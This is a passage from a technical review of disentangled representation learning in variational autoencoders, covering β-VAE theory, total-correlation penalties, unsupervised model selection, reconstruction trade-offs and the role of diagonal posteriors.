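The product wa is the factor by which the model shrinks the original value when it reconstructs it from the mean. Since w² cannot be negative, this solution exists only if λ is greater than βσ². Otherwise the best choice is w = 0, and the latent variable's posterior is the same as its prior for every image, which is posterior collapse limited to one variable. In a direction where w is not zero, the KL term is ½ log(λ/βσ²). The table gives the reconstruction scale, with the KL term in nats in brackets.

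| Variance of the direction | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 (1.15) | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.50 (0.35) |
| 4 | 0.75 (0.69) | 0.50 (0.35) | 0 (0) |
| 1.5 | 0.33 (0.20) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Raising β from 1 to 2 therefore removes the weakest direction and shrinks the other two. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023) reaches the same solution and threshold for data made of a signal plus noise, where the latent variable collapses once β reaches the sum of the signal and noise variances. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) gives exact conditions for collapse with several latent variables and shows that a small enough β always prevents it. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) covers the case used here, in which the encoder also learns its noise.

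For disentanglement, it matters that β and the decoder's assumed noise variance σ² appear in the formulas only as a product. Doubling either one has the same effect on the reconstruction, so β = 1 is less special than it looks. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, the decoder recovers the true signal strength, given plenty of data, when β equals the variance of the noise in the data.

Directions with the least variance in the data drop out first, but variance may have little to do with importance to a person. A change in someone's gaze alters fewer pixels than a change in a plain background. Higgins and colleagues observed in practice that a high β could lose factors that made only minor changes to the pixels. If two factors have the same variance, every rotated pair of directions in their plane has that variance too, so in this linear model the penalty on information does not favor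 the unmixed pair.

### What the KL term contains

The KL term penalizes several things at once. To separate them, consider the distribution of latent values over the whole data set, which researchers call the aggregated posterior, q(z). To draw from it, pick an image at random, encode it, and draw z from the resulting q(z|x). Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, show that, for a factorized prior, the KL term averaged over the data is exactly

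I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first part is the mutual information between images and latent variables. The second is the total correlation, which is zero only if the latent variables are independent over the data set. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, for example, it is 0.51 nats. The last part compares the distribution of each latent variable, taken alone, with its prior.

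A β-VAE puts more weight on all three parts of the KL term: the mutual information between the image and the latent variables, the total correlation among the latent variables, and each latent variable's divergence from its prior. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) argue that only the total correlation should get more weight. Penalizing the mutual information removes detail from the reconstructions, and they consider it neither necessary nor desirable for disentanglement. They cite InfoGAN, which rewards mutual information between the image and some of its latent variables. Chen and colleagues claim that the β-VAE works because it penalizes total correlation. Both groups therefore kept the usual weights of the VAE objective and added an extra penalty on total correlation. Their objectives are equivalent. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE gives the total correlation a weight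 of β, while Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds γ to its existing weight of 1, so β = 1 + γ.

The methods differ in how they estimate the penalty, which is difficult because q(z) is an average over every image in the data set. β-TCVAE estimates q(z) from a small batch. A naive average over the batch would usually be too low, because a given z is very probable under the posterior of the image it came from but very improbable under those of most other images. Chen and colleagues always include the source image in the average and reweight the result. The estimate is still biased, but it needs no extra network or settings.

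FactorVAE does use an extra network, trained as follows:

1. Encode a batch of images and draw a latent vector for each. These vectors are samples from q(z).
2. Shuffle the values of each latent variable separately across the batch. This breaks any dependence between variables, so the shuffled vectors are approximately samples from ∏ q(zⱼ).
3. Train a classifier to give the probability D that a vector is an unshuffled one.
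4. Use the average of log(D/(1 − D)) over unshuffled vectors as the estimate of total correlation, and train the encoder and decoder to reduce it.

If the classifier can't distinguish the two kinds of vector, D is ½ everywhere and the estimate is zero. Training a network against a classifier is often unstable in GANs, but Kim and Mnih found it stable here with batches of 64, probably because the classifier takes ten latent variables as input instead of thousands of pixels.

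DIP-VAE avoids both kinds of estimate by using only the covariance matrix of the latent variables. It penalizes the difference between this matrix and the identity matrix, in which every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the sampled values, which include the encoder's noise. Covariances are easy to compute, but they don't capture nonlinear dependence. For example, if a variable's distribution is symmetric around zero, its covariance with its own square is zero, even though the variable completely determines the square.

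Kim and Mnih warn that low total correlation is necessary for disentanglement but not sufficient. If every latent variable collapses to the prior, the total correlation is zero but the representation is useless. In the linear example, the latent variables at the best solution are independent over the data set and each has exactly the distribution of its prior, so the last two parts of the KL term are zero and only mutual information remains. An extra penalty on total correlation would change nothing. The weight on mutual information determines which directions that model keeps, and FactorVAE and β-TCVAE leave this weight at its ordinary value. Deep networks are not linear, and their total correlation usually isn't zero, so the penalty can affect them. But the example makes it doubtful that total correlation fully explains how the β-VAE separates factors.

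### Letting information in gradually

Burgess and colleagues offered a different account, based on how much each factor helps the reconstruction. They trained a simplified model on dSprites, the black-and-white shapes, giving it the true factors as input and letting it learn how much noise to add to each one. They held the total KL close to a target C and raised C slowly from 0.5 to 25 nats. The model transmitted only horizontal and vertical position below 5 nats and began to transmit size at about 6. Shape and rotation came later, and the reconstructions were good by 23.8 nats.

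The model encodes position first because a shape drawn a few pixels out of place gets most of its edge pixels wrong. Once the position is precise enough, the next nat reduces reconstruction error more if it encodes size. Similarly, in the linear example, as the total KL grows from zero, the first 0.46 nats go to the direction with variance 10. Further increases are split between that direction and the one with variance 4, and the third direction starts to receive a share at about 1.44 nats.

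The order in which factors appear doesn't by itself explain why a new factor should get its own latent variable. Burgess and colleagues suggest two pressures. First, putting the new factor on an unused variable leaves the existing code undisturbed. Second, factors differ in how precisely the model needs to encode them, so they need different amounts of noise. Because the encoder's noise is independent between latent variables, it can be set separately for each factor only if each factor has its own variable. This second pressure disappears when two factors need the same precision. In the dSprites experiment, horizontal and vertical position always received equal shares of the KL, so this argument doesn't rule out a model that uses two diagonal directions instead, which are the directions that confused participants in the study by Ross and colleagues.

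These observations led to a training schedule, later called AnnealedVAE or CCI-VAE, with the objective

E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

On dSprites, Burgess and colleagues raised C, the target for the KL term, from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and set the penalty weight γ to 1,000 to keep the term near C. On a colored version of the data, latent traversals showed position, size, shape, rotation and color changing separately, and the reconstructions were sharper than those of a fixed-β model. They did not report disentanglement scores for this result, and the method did less well in later comparisons with many random seeds.

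### From one good model to thousands

The first scores for the β-VAE were high. On dSprites, Higgins and colleagues reported 99.23% on their own β-VAE score with β = 4, compared with 61.58% for an ordinary VAE, 73.5% for InfoGAN and 84.9% for principal component analysis, a linear method. They trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty results to exclude failed runs, so the reported figures are a poor guide to what a single training run will produce. The score is also lenient. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE that scored 100% (leaving out the shape factor) even though it had learned position and size but ignored rotation completely, because a classifier can identify the missing factor by elimination.

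The right β was also hard to know in advance. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for dSprites, 5 for chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. Part of the difference comes from the number of pixels and latent variables, since the reconstruction term is summed over pixels and the KL term over latent variables. Even after correcting for both, they found that disentanglement first rose with β and then fell. When β was too high, the latent variables could no longer carry all the factors, and the model mixed factors together to keep the KL term as low as possible.

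Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, give a theoretical reason to expect an intermediate β to work best. They prove that, at the trained optimum, raising β can never increase the KL term or the reconstruction term, and that the ordinary evidence lower bound is highest at β = 1. They also point out that a β-VAE favors latent variables that are independent given the image, whereas factors that are independent across the data set usually become dependent once the image is known. For example, if a pixel's brightness is the sum of two independent lights, then at a given brightness a stronger first light means a weaker second one. In a linear model with independent sources, they found numerically that the true sources were inferred best at a finite β. If the decoder is fixed and only the encoder learns, the encoder matches the decoder's posterior most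 closely at β = 1, so any gain from a higher β must come from its effect on the decoder.

Locatello and colleagues tested in 2019 how much these methods achieve in ordinary use. They trained β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE and AnnealedVAE on seven data sets, with six strengths of the extra penalty and 50 random seeds for every combination, or 12,600 models in all. The seed determines the network's initial weights and other random choices in training. Every model had ten latent variables and the same network design, so that differences in scores would come from the objective, the strength of the penalty or chance. They fixed the strengths beforehand, so some methods might have done better with a value they did not try.

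No method was consistently best, and the ranges of scores overlapped heavily. Locatello and colleagues found that the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and that the objective and regularization strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the random seed, and a run with a good seed and a poor regularization strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good strength.

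Their conclusion that the seed and the settings matter more than the method is based on these figures. It holds for the seed and the strength combined. Separately, the seed accounts for the largest share, but the objective's 37% is larger than the 22 points that the strength adds. The variation between seeds would matter little if one could recognize the good runs afterwards, since anyone can train more seeds.

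### Choosing a model without labels

Someone with labels for every factor can easily recognize a good run by computing a disentanglement score, but they could also use those labels in training. The methods in this section are meant for data without labels. Locatello and colleagues tested quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL term, the evidence lower bound and the estimated total correlation, and found that none was reliably related to the disentanglement scores.

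They also tried to transfer good settings from labelled data sets, using the retraining test described earlier across data sets as well as across scores. The table shows the 2019 results as the percentage of trials in which the retrained model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one. A procedure no better than chance would get about 50%.

| Judged by | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
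| The same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| A different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Realistically, a user will have a new data set without labels, which is the case in the right-hand column. Choosing settings based on another data set is then only slightly better than choosing at random. Settings did transfer well between dSprites and its colored version, which suggests that transfer works when the two data sets are nearly the same. Even with good settings, the result still depends on the random seed.

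*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) proposes selecting models by comparing those trained from different random seeds. The method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), assumes that disentangled models trained on the same data resemble one another, while entangled models each mix the factors differently. It trains many seeds at each setting, then compares the models in pairs by measuring how strongly each latent variable in one is related to each variable in the other. A pair scores highly if each variable in use has one clear counterpart, even if the counterpart is in a different position or has the opposite sign. A model's final score is the median over its pairs.

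Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, reusing many that Locatello and colleagues had trained. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four scores that use labels, or 0.60 when the comparison spanned all settings. The average correlation among the four scores was only slightly higher, at 0.67. Using five comparisons per model still gave a correlation of 0.51 with the β-VAE score on dSprites, compared with 0.61 when using 45.

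UDR doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because it relies on the tendency of a particular family of models to settle on the same axes, and it is only as reliable as that tendency. In the linear example, every seed would find the directions of greatest variance, and UDR would give them all a high score whether or not a person could name what those directions represent. Duan and colleagues list other limits. UDR misses a single good model among bad ones, because no other model resembles it. Models that find only some of the factors often score higher than models that find all of them. The method also assumes that each factor is a single number that rises or falls steadily, which rules out shape, and it requires training many models in order to choose one. UDR therefore makes it feasible to select VAEs of this kind without labels, but a person still has to check what the chosen variables represent.

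### Independent samples, correlated means

The penalties in β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE-II apply to sampled latent values, which include the encoder's noise, but researchers use the means as the representation. In the 2019 study, Locatello and colleagues fitted one normal distribution to the samples and another to the means, then computed the total correlation of each. As the penalty grew stronger, total correlation generally fell for the samples and generally rose for the means.

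Both can happen because the noise is independent between latent variables, so it adds to their variances but not to their covariances. Suppose the means of two latent variables have a variance of 0.04 each across the data set and a correlation of 0.9, and the noise has a variance of 0.96. The sampled values then have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.036. Their total correlation is less than 0.001 nats, compared with 0.83 for the means. A higher β makes the noise a larger share of each variable (by the earlier formula s² = βσ²/λ), so the noise can hide more dependence between the means without removing it.

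DIP-VAE-I was the exception. It kept the total correlation of the means low throughout, as expected, since it penalizes their covariance. In the extended study by Locatello and colleagues, DIP-VAE-II also produced nearly uncorrelated means on 3D Shapes, but not on dSprites. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) identifies the same problem in FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, and constructs cases in which the samples look independent while the means are strongly dependent.

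Such hidden dependence is most likely in variables that have almost collapsed. In *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) distinguish active variables, which the decoder always uses, from passive ones, which it ignores, and mixed ones, which it uses only for some images. They note earlier findings that the means of passive variables correlate with those of other variables. In their own tests, passive variables slightly but consistently improved a simple classifier once all variables were put on the same scale, so collapse had shrunk the information but not entirely removed it. Their method for finding active variables measures the entropy of each variable's means and needs neither labels nor a Gaussian prior. It can identify which variables carry information, but not whether each carries a single factor, and by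 itself it does not reliably separate active variables from mixed ones.

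## What does reweighting cost in reconstruction, and can the cost be avoided?

Raising β usually makes a VAE's images worse. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard explanation, which is that the latent variables become better separated but retain less information about the input, so the decoder reconstructs it less accurately.

The missing information shows up as blur. Suppose two portraits differ only in whether light glints in the eyes, and the encoder gives both the same latent values. A decoder trained to minimize squared pixel error will learn to output the average of the two, with a half-bright smudge in the eyes that neither portrait contains. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (Uppal, Takida and colleagues, 2025) describes how reconstructions move towards such averages at high β.

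In *β-VAE Reproducibility*, Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) measured the damage from reweighting on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a model's images with real ones using features from an image-recognition network. A lower FID is better.

| β | FID on CIFAR-10 | FID on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 198 | 132 |
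| 1 | 171 | 164 |
| 4 | 221 | 205 |
| 10 | 267 | 253 |

From β = 1 upwards, the images get steadily worse on both datasets. The reversal between 0.1 and 1 on CIFAR-10 may be due to chance, since Fil and colleagues trained only two models per setting. They also cite a GAN from about the same time that reached an FID of 29.3 on CIFAR-10, so these VAEs produced poor images at any β. More recently, Uppal and colleagues used a diffusion model to restore lost detail before decoding, and report an FID of 17.9 on celebrity faces, against 99.8 for a β-VAE.

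### Error and disentanglement as β rises

If the trade-off were simple, every increase in β would improve disentanglement and increase reconstruction error. In *L-VAE*, Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) compared the two on four data sets: dSprites, Falcor3D, MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) and Isaac3D (a robot arm in a kitchen). They varied the batch size and the number of training steps, and for each method kept the model with the best β-VAE score on held-out images. For the β-VAE, they also chose between β = 2 and β = 4.

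| Data set | Higher β chosen | Error at β = 1 | Error at higher β | MIG at β = 1 | MIG at higher β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 2 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| MPI3D | 2 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Falcor3D | 4 | 215.0 | 105.2 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Isaac3D | 2 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Only dSprites and Isaac3D show the expected trade-off. On MPI3D, reconstruction error rose by over a third while MIG stayed the same. On Falcor3D, the error halved. This can't be an effect of β on fully trained models, because Sikka and colleagues proved that raising β never improves the reconstruction term at the optimum. The selection rule is a more likely cause. It was based only on disentanglement, so it could pick a model that had stopped training early and still reconstructed badly.

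When Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues plotted all their runs, a lower β tended to give a better β-VAE score on MPI3D and Isaac3D, and the best range on MPI3D included values below 1. Fil and colleagues found the same on MPI3D-toy, a simplified rendering of the robot arm, where β = 0.1 scored best of the four values they tried. They suggest that complex images produce a larger reconstruction error relative to the KL term, so the effect of a given β varies between data sets.

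For the same effect, a program that averages the reconstruction error over pixels needs a far smaller β than one that sums it, which makes a best value below 1 less surprising. More importantly, on some data the models that separated the factors better also reconstructed better.

### Scores that fall because the latent variables are empty

At high β, reconstruction and disentanglement get worse together. In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) trained convolutional VAEs with 15 latent variables on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D-real, a set of photographs of a real robot arm. They used eight values of β from 1 to 256 and ten random seeds. On all three data sets, MIG and SAP peaked at an intermediate β and then declined, most markedly on MPI3D-real.

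Vu and colleagues attribute the decline to lost information. If no latent variable contains information about a factor, the best and second-best variables both score zero, so the gap between them, which MIG and SAP measure, is also zero. A low score can therefore mean either that the latent variables mix the factors or that they hardly encode them at all.

Their theorem concerns a linear encoder and decoder with normally distributed data and noise. It states that for every β above 1, repeatedly solving the conditions for the best encoder and decoder drives the information in the latent variables to zero. The conditions combine to give B = B/β, where B is the matrix by which the encoder multiplies the data, and for β > 1 only B = 0 satisfies this equation.

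This is much harsher than the earlier linear example, in which a direction with variance 10 survived any β below 10. There, the decoder's noise variance was fixed at 1, so the first small amount of information about that direction improved the reconstruction term by ten times its size in nats. Vu and colleagues let the decoder learn the full covariance of its noise, so it can set the noise variance in that direction to 10 and treat the variation as noise. Each nat of information then improves the reconstruction term by exactly 1 nat, so for any β above 1 the penalty exceeds the improvement.

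In simulations with 100 measured variables, ten latent variables and five factors, the scores collapsed above β = 1, as expected, both when Vu and colleagues iterated the conditions directly and when they used an ordinary optimizer. The scores of their deep networks fell more gradually. Those decoders predict each pixel separately once the latent values are known, so they can't model a moving shape as noise shared by hundreds of pixels, and encoding a nat of information about its position reduces the error by many nats. The theorem gives a reason for the fall at high β, but it doesn't predict where a deep network's scores will peak or explain why they rise before that.

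To prevent the collapse, Vu and colleagues add λ times the squared reconstruction error to the β-VAE's loss, and call the result the λβ-VAE. Learning a larger noise variance no longer excuses a bad reconstruction. In the linear model, their conditions imply that a direction with variance v survives if

1 + 2λv > β

Increasing the penalty weight λ lowers the variance threshold above which directions are preserved, but does not remove it. At β = 32, the threshold is about 3.9 when λ is 4 and about 0.5 when λ is 32.

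They trained the deep networks as ordinary β-VAEs for 150,000 steps, then for another 50,000 steps with the penalty. On dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D-real, a positive λ improved the reconstructions and kept MIG and SAP from collapsing at large β.

Adding this penalty may not differ much from lowering β. With a decoder whose noise variance is fixed at 1, it is exactly equivalent to dividing β by 1 + 2λ, so λ = 4 turns a β of 32 into 3.6. The deep networks used a different pixel loss, which makes the equivalence inexact, but both losses penalize inaccurate pixels. The natural comparison is with a model whose β drops for the last 50,000 steps. The λβ-VAE has two weights to tune instead of one, and Vu and colleagues choose them by combining the reconstruction error with MIG, which requires labels for the factors. They also acknowledge that keeping information in the latent variables does not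 make the true factors identifiable.

### Lowering β during training

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *DynamicVAE*, do lower β as training proceeds. Their idea is that a high β matters while the factors are separating and does only harm afterwards. On dSprites they start at β = 150 and hand control to a feedback rule that works much like a thermostat:

1. Average the KL term over the last five training steps.
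2. Compare the average with a target.
3. Raise β if the KL term is above the target, and lower β if it is below.

Shao and colleagues raise the target from 0.5 to 20 nats, by 0.15 nats every 6,000 steps. They raise it slowly because factors that enter the latent variables at the same time tend to get mixed. By the end, β has fallen below 1.

Over five seeds, the method scored 0.478 on RMIG, a more robust variant of MIG. FactorVAE scored 0.476, a β-VAE with β = 4 scored 0.163 and a plain VAE 0.045. The method's reconstruction error was about 11.8, close to the plain VAE's and much lower than FactorVAE's or the β-VAE's. Once the factors had separated, further training reduced the error while RMIG stayed stable. The method's average RMIG combines high scores for the two position factors (0.72 each) and size (0.65) with low scores for shape (0.20) and rotation (0.10).

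On dSprites, at least, the drop in reconstruction quality nearly disappeared. But the user has to choose a starting β, a final target and two settings for the controller, and the schedule alone takes 780,000 steps. Shao and colleagues suggest a target no higher than the KL term of a fully trained plain VAE, which means training one first. They also removed three refinements one at a time (the high starting β, the smoothed target and the averaging). RMIG fell only to between 0.456 and 0.464, a change about as large as the spread between seeds. All three versions kept the slowly rising target, which may account for most of the method's benefit.

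A later test by Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues was much less favorable. DynamicVAE reconstructed worse than the β-VAE on all four data sets, with an error of 31.6 against 25.0 on dSprites and 35.6 against 17.1 on Isaac3D. Its MIG was about equal on dSprites (0.31 against 0.30) and lower on the other three. However, the researchers capped training at 300,000 steps, by which point the original schedule would have reached a target of only 8 nats. The test therefore suggests that the method performs poorly without its long schedule, but it doesn't refute the original result.

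Their own method, L-VAE, learns the weights of the two terms along with the networks. It minimizes

error/a + KL/b + a + b

where a and b are positive numbers and a/b plays the part of β. The last two terms stop the model from shrinking its loss by making a and b enormous. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a/b = √(error/KL), so the rule balances the sizes of the two terms and takes no account of whether the factors have separated. It nevertheless settled on sensible values, between 0.95 and 2.34. On dSprites, L-VAE matched the β-VAE's MIG of 0.30 with an error of 21.1 instead of 25.0. On Isaac3D the error fell from 17.1 to 13.0, but MIG fell as well, from 0.22 to 0.17. The plain VAE's error on dSprites was 12.5, so L-VAE recovered only about a third of what the β-VAE had lost. It removes the search over β, though Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues still used labels to choose the batch size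 and the stopping point.

### A prior with preferred directions

It is also possible to leave β at 1 and change the prior. The standard Gaussian prior favors no rotation of the latent variables over any other. Stühmer, Turner and Nowozin (2019), in *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, replace it with a prior that has preferred directions. In its simplest form, the density is proportional to

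exp(−τ Σ|zⱼ|ᵖ)

where τ sets the scale. With p = 2 this is a Gaussian, and in two dimensions the curves of equal density are circles. With p above 2 they bulge into rounded squares whose sides run along the axes, and with p below 2 they become rounded diamonds. The positions of the shapes in dSprites fill a square. A prior with p above 2 therefore fits best if each latent variable carries one coordinate, while a prior with p below 2 fits better if the latent variables carry the two diagonals.

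The full version, ISA-VAE, divides the latent variables into groups that are independent of one another but allows dependence within each group. Theorem 1 does not cover this prior because it isn't factorized, but falling outside the theorem doesn't by itself guarantee disentanglement.

Stühmer and colleagues trained 50 models per setting on dSprites. With β = 1, their prior gave a higher mean and median MIG than a Gaussian prior. The β-VAE and β-TCVAE could reach still higher scores, but only with poor reconstructions. On a set of synthetic 3D faces, ISA-VAE at β = 1 achieved the highest MIG of any method they tried. On Cars3D, images of cars from different angles, ISA-VAE beat the β-VAE at β = 1, but the advantage shrank as β rose to 4. A better prior can apparently provide some of the disentanglement that would otherwise require extra weight on the KL term (a high β).

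The method requires an assumption about how the factors are distributed. Stühmer and colleagues set the exponent p to 2.2 within each group on dSprites because they knew that the positions fill a square, and to 1.9 on the faces because it gave better results. Someone with unlabeled data from an unknown process has neither piece of information. Learning the exponents during training avoids the choice, and on the faces it further improved the balance between MIG and reconstruction error. The most common learned values were 1.95, 1.98 and 2.17, so a slight departure from the Gaussian seems to be enough.

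### A larger network and longer training

Entrants in a 2019 public competition tried to build the most disentangled model of the MPI3D robot-arm images. The winners, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2019, *Disentanglement Challenge*), enlarged FactorVAE's network and trained it for longer rather than inventing a new penalty. Their theory was that a model that reconstructs better will also align better with the true factors.

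| Training steps | MIG | SAP | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.14 |
| 500,000 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.389 | 0.155 | 0.52 |

The improvement is large, and nearly all of the gain in MIG came in the second half of training, so comparisons that stop every method at 30,000 steps could be badly misleading. But Qiao and colleagues don't report reconstruction errors, so the central step of their argument is untested. Longer training may have helped the scores in some other way. They concede that this part of the experiment may not be sufficient, and the table doesn't include the spread over random seeds.

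Adding latent variables did not help in the same way. Going from 256 to 3,072 raised DCI from 0.58 to 0.67 but cut MIG from 0.42 to 0.01, probably because many of the variables carry the same factor, which makes the representation less compact but no less modular. The larger model would be worse for anyone who wants a single slider per factor. The winning recipe traded the loss in reconstruction for more computation, with about 33 times as many training steps and a bigger network at each step.

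### Changing what counts as an error

All of these methods keep the usual measure of reconstruction error, which compares images pixel by pixel. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (Michlo, Klein and James, 2022) argues that this measure is the main source of disentanglement in VAEs. Because the encoder adds noise, the decoder sometimes receives a code that could belong to a neighboring image. The resulting error is smallest if neighbors look alike, so training places images with a small pixel difference close together in the latent space. In most benchmark data, a small pixel difference happens to go with a small difference in a factor. Making a disc slightly larger, for example, changes only the pixels around its edge.

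To test this, they built XYSquares, a data set in which the coincidence fails. Each image shows a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide, on a black background. Each square can occupy any position on an 8 × 8 grid, which gives 8⁶ = 262,144 images, and the positions of a given square never overlap. If the red square moves, 64 red pixels go dark and 64 others light up, whether it has moved one place or seven. A model therefore cannot learn from the pixel error that neighboring positions are close, although a person sees this immediately.

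The β-VAE and Ada-GVAE both scored far lower on these images than on the usual benchmarks, even though Ada-GVAE has the extra help of training on pairs of images that share some factors. The scores recovered when Michlo and colleagues reduced the grid spacing from 8 pixels towards 1, so that neighboring squares overlapped.

They then went back to the original spacing and changed the loss instead, adding a second comparison between blurred copies of the two images:

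error(x, x̂) + α error(blur(x), blur(x̂))

where x̂ is the reconstruction and α = 63² compensates for a blur that averages over 63 × 63 pixels. Two blurred squares overlap more the closer they are, so the loss now reflects distance. Both methods' scores improved significantly. The ordinary error stays in the objective, so the decoder still has to draw sharp squares.

This remedy doesn't require a narrower channel, but somebody has to know beforehand that position matters and that blurring will reveal it. Michlo and colleagues acknowledge that this is supervision by the researcher, and that it's impractical for data whose factors are unknown. Their experiment also suggests that how much disentanglement worsens reconstruction depends on how the loss measures error as well as on β.

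Pixel distances cannot fully explain this, however. As Michlo and colleagues note, rotating the latent space leaves every distance between the encoder's means unchanged. The reconstruction loss can therefore explain why similar images receive similar codes, but not why horizontal position is encoded in one latent variable and vertical position in another.

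## Why do ordinary variational autoencoders partly separate factors, and can that tendency be strengthened?

An ordinary VAE often separates some of the factors in simple image data, even though its prior favors no rotation of the latent variables over any other. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, attribute this tendency to the diagonal covariance matrix of the encoder's approximate posterior, which allows no correlations between latent variables. They assume that the diagonal form became standard because it is easy to compute, hence the "by accident" in their title.

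If the encoder could output any normal distribution, it could rotate its posterior along with the latent variables, and the objective would keep the same value. A diagonal posterior can't rotate with them unless its standard deviations are all equal.

### The price of a rotation

The linear model used earlier to explain β shows how large the effect is. With β = 1 and pixel noise of variance 1, the latent variable for a data direction of variance 10 has a posterior variance of 1/10, and the one for a direction of variance 4 has a posterior variance of 1/4. Their precisions (1 divided by the variance) are therefore 10 and 4. The two latent variables are uncorrelated given the image, so a diagonal posterior is exact.

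Rotating the latent variables by 45 degrees turns the matrix of precisions from [[10, 0], [0, 4]] into [[7, 3], [3, 7]]. The 3s mean that the new variables are correlated given the image, which a diagonal posterior cannot express. The best it can do is to use a precision of 7 for each variable. Its KL divergence from the true posterior is then

½ ln((7 × 7)/(10 × 4)) = ½ ln(49/40) ≈ 0.10 nats

where 40 is the determinant of the true precision matrix, which no rotation changes. Because this divergence is the gap between the VAE objective and the log-probability of the image, the rotated model scores 0.10 nats less per image.

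| Precisions before rotation | Cost of a 10-degree rotation | Cost of a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 and 4 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 and 4 | 0.26 | 0.96 |

When the precisions are equal, rotation leaves the matrix unchanged, so there is no penalty for rotating and no preferred axis. The preference for particular axes comes entirely from differences in how precisely the model encodes each direction, as Burgess and colleagues had suspected.

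Raising β strengthens the preference. At β = 2, the precisions in the linear model fall to 5 and 2, but their ratio stays the same and β multiplies the divergence, so a 45-degree rotation increases the loss by 0.20 nats instead of 0.10. This increase keeps growing with β until β is large enough to remove one of the directions. The β-VAE therefore has a way to separate factors that does not depend on total correlation, which is already zero at the best solution of this model.

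### From one linear model to a deep network

A deep decoder is not linear, so Rolínek and colleagues study its Jacobian at each image's latent mean. Each column of the Jacobian shows how the pixels change when one latent variable moves slightly. Noise in a latent variable damages the reconstruction in proportion to the squared length of its column, so the encoder should give most of its limited precision to the variables with the longest columns. In one example, where the squared lengths are 50 and 3, rotating the variables by 45 degrees more than doubles the error caused by the noise, from 24.5 to 52.4. Both columns are then fairly long, so much noise in either variable damages the reconstruction.

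Their theorem holds the rest of the objective fixed and lets only the local rotation and the noise levels vary, for a given total KL. At every optimum, the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal. Two columns are orthogonal if their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero, as happens, for example, when the two latent variables affect different pixels.

The theorem concerns a simplified objective, in which every latent variable is either precise or ignored by the decoder. In the networks that Rolínek and colleagues trained, this simplification changed the KL term by less than 3% for at least 90% of training. Orthogonal columns also don't quite determine the axes. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) resolve this for linear models by proving that the simplified linear VAE reproduces principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular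 directions in the data and ranks them by variance. A nonlinear VAE does something similar around each image separately.

Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation on dSprites by giving a β-VAE a full covariance matrix and changing nothing else. The first score below is a variant of MIG. The second measures how far the Jacobian's columns are from orthogonal, and a random decoder scores 1.86.

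| Model | Disentanglement | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal posterior | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE, diagonal posterior | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |

Without the diagonal restriction, the β-VAE did little better than a plain autoencoder. Simon and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, replacing the diagonal posterior with a normalizing flow, which can represent correlated and curved distributions. On 3D Shapes, DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 and MIG from 0.23 to 0.06, and on dSprites, DCI fell from 0.19 to 0.10. The more flexible posterior can match the factorized prior more closely, so it should have helped if matching the prior were what separated the factors.

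The ordinary β-VAE's DCI on 3D Shapes had a standard deviation of 0.30 over ten seeds, so the size of that drop is uncertain. But all five scores that Simon and colleagues computed fell on both data sets. The full-covariance test isolates the effect of the correlations better than the flow test, because a flow changes more than the correlations, but the results of the two tests agree.

Simon and colleagues show that a normalizing flow trained with a standard normal prior minimizes a loss that contains the same total correlation term as the VAE's. Standard flows still leave the factors mixed. They conclude that, to separate the factors, a VAE needs both the prior, which favors variables that are independent over the whole data set, and the diagonal posterior, which favors variables whose effects around each image are orthogonal.

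### Independent mechanism analysis

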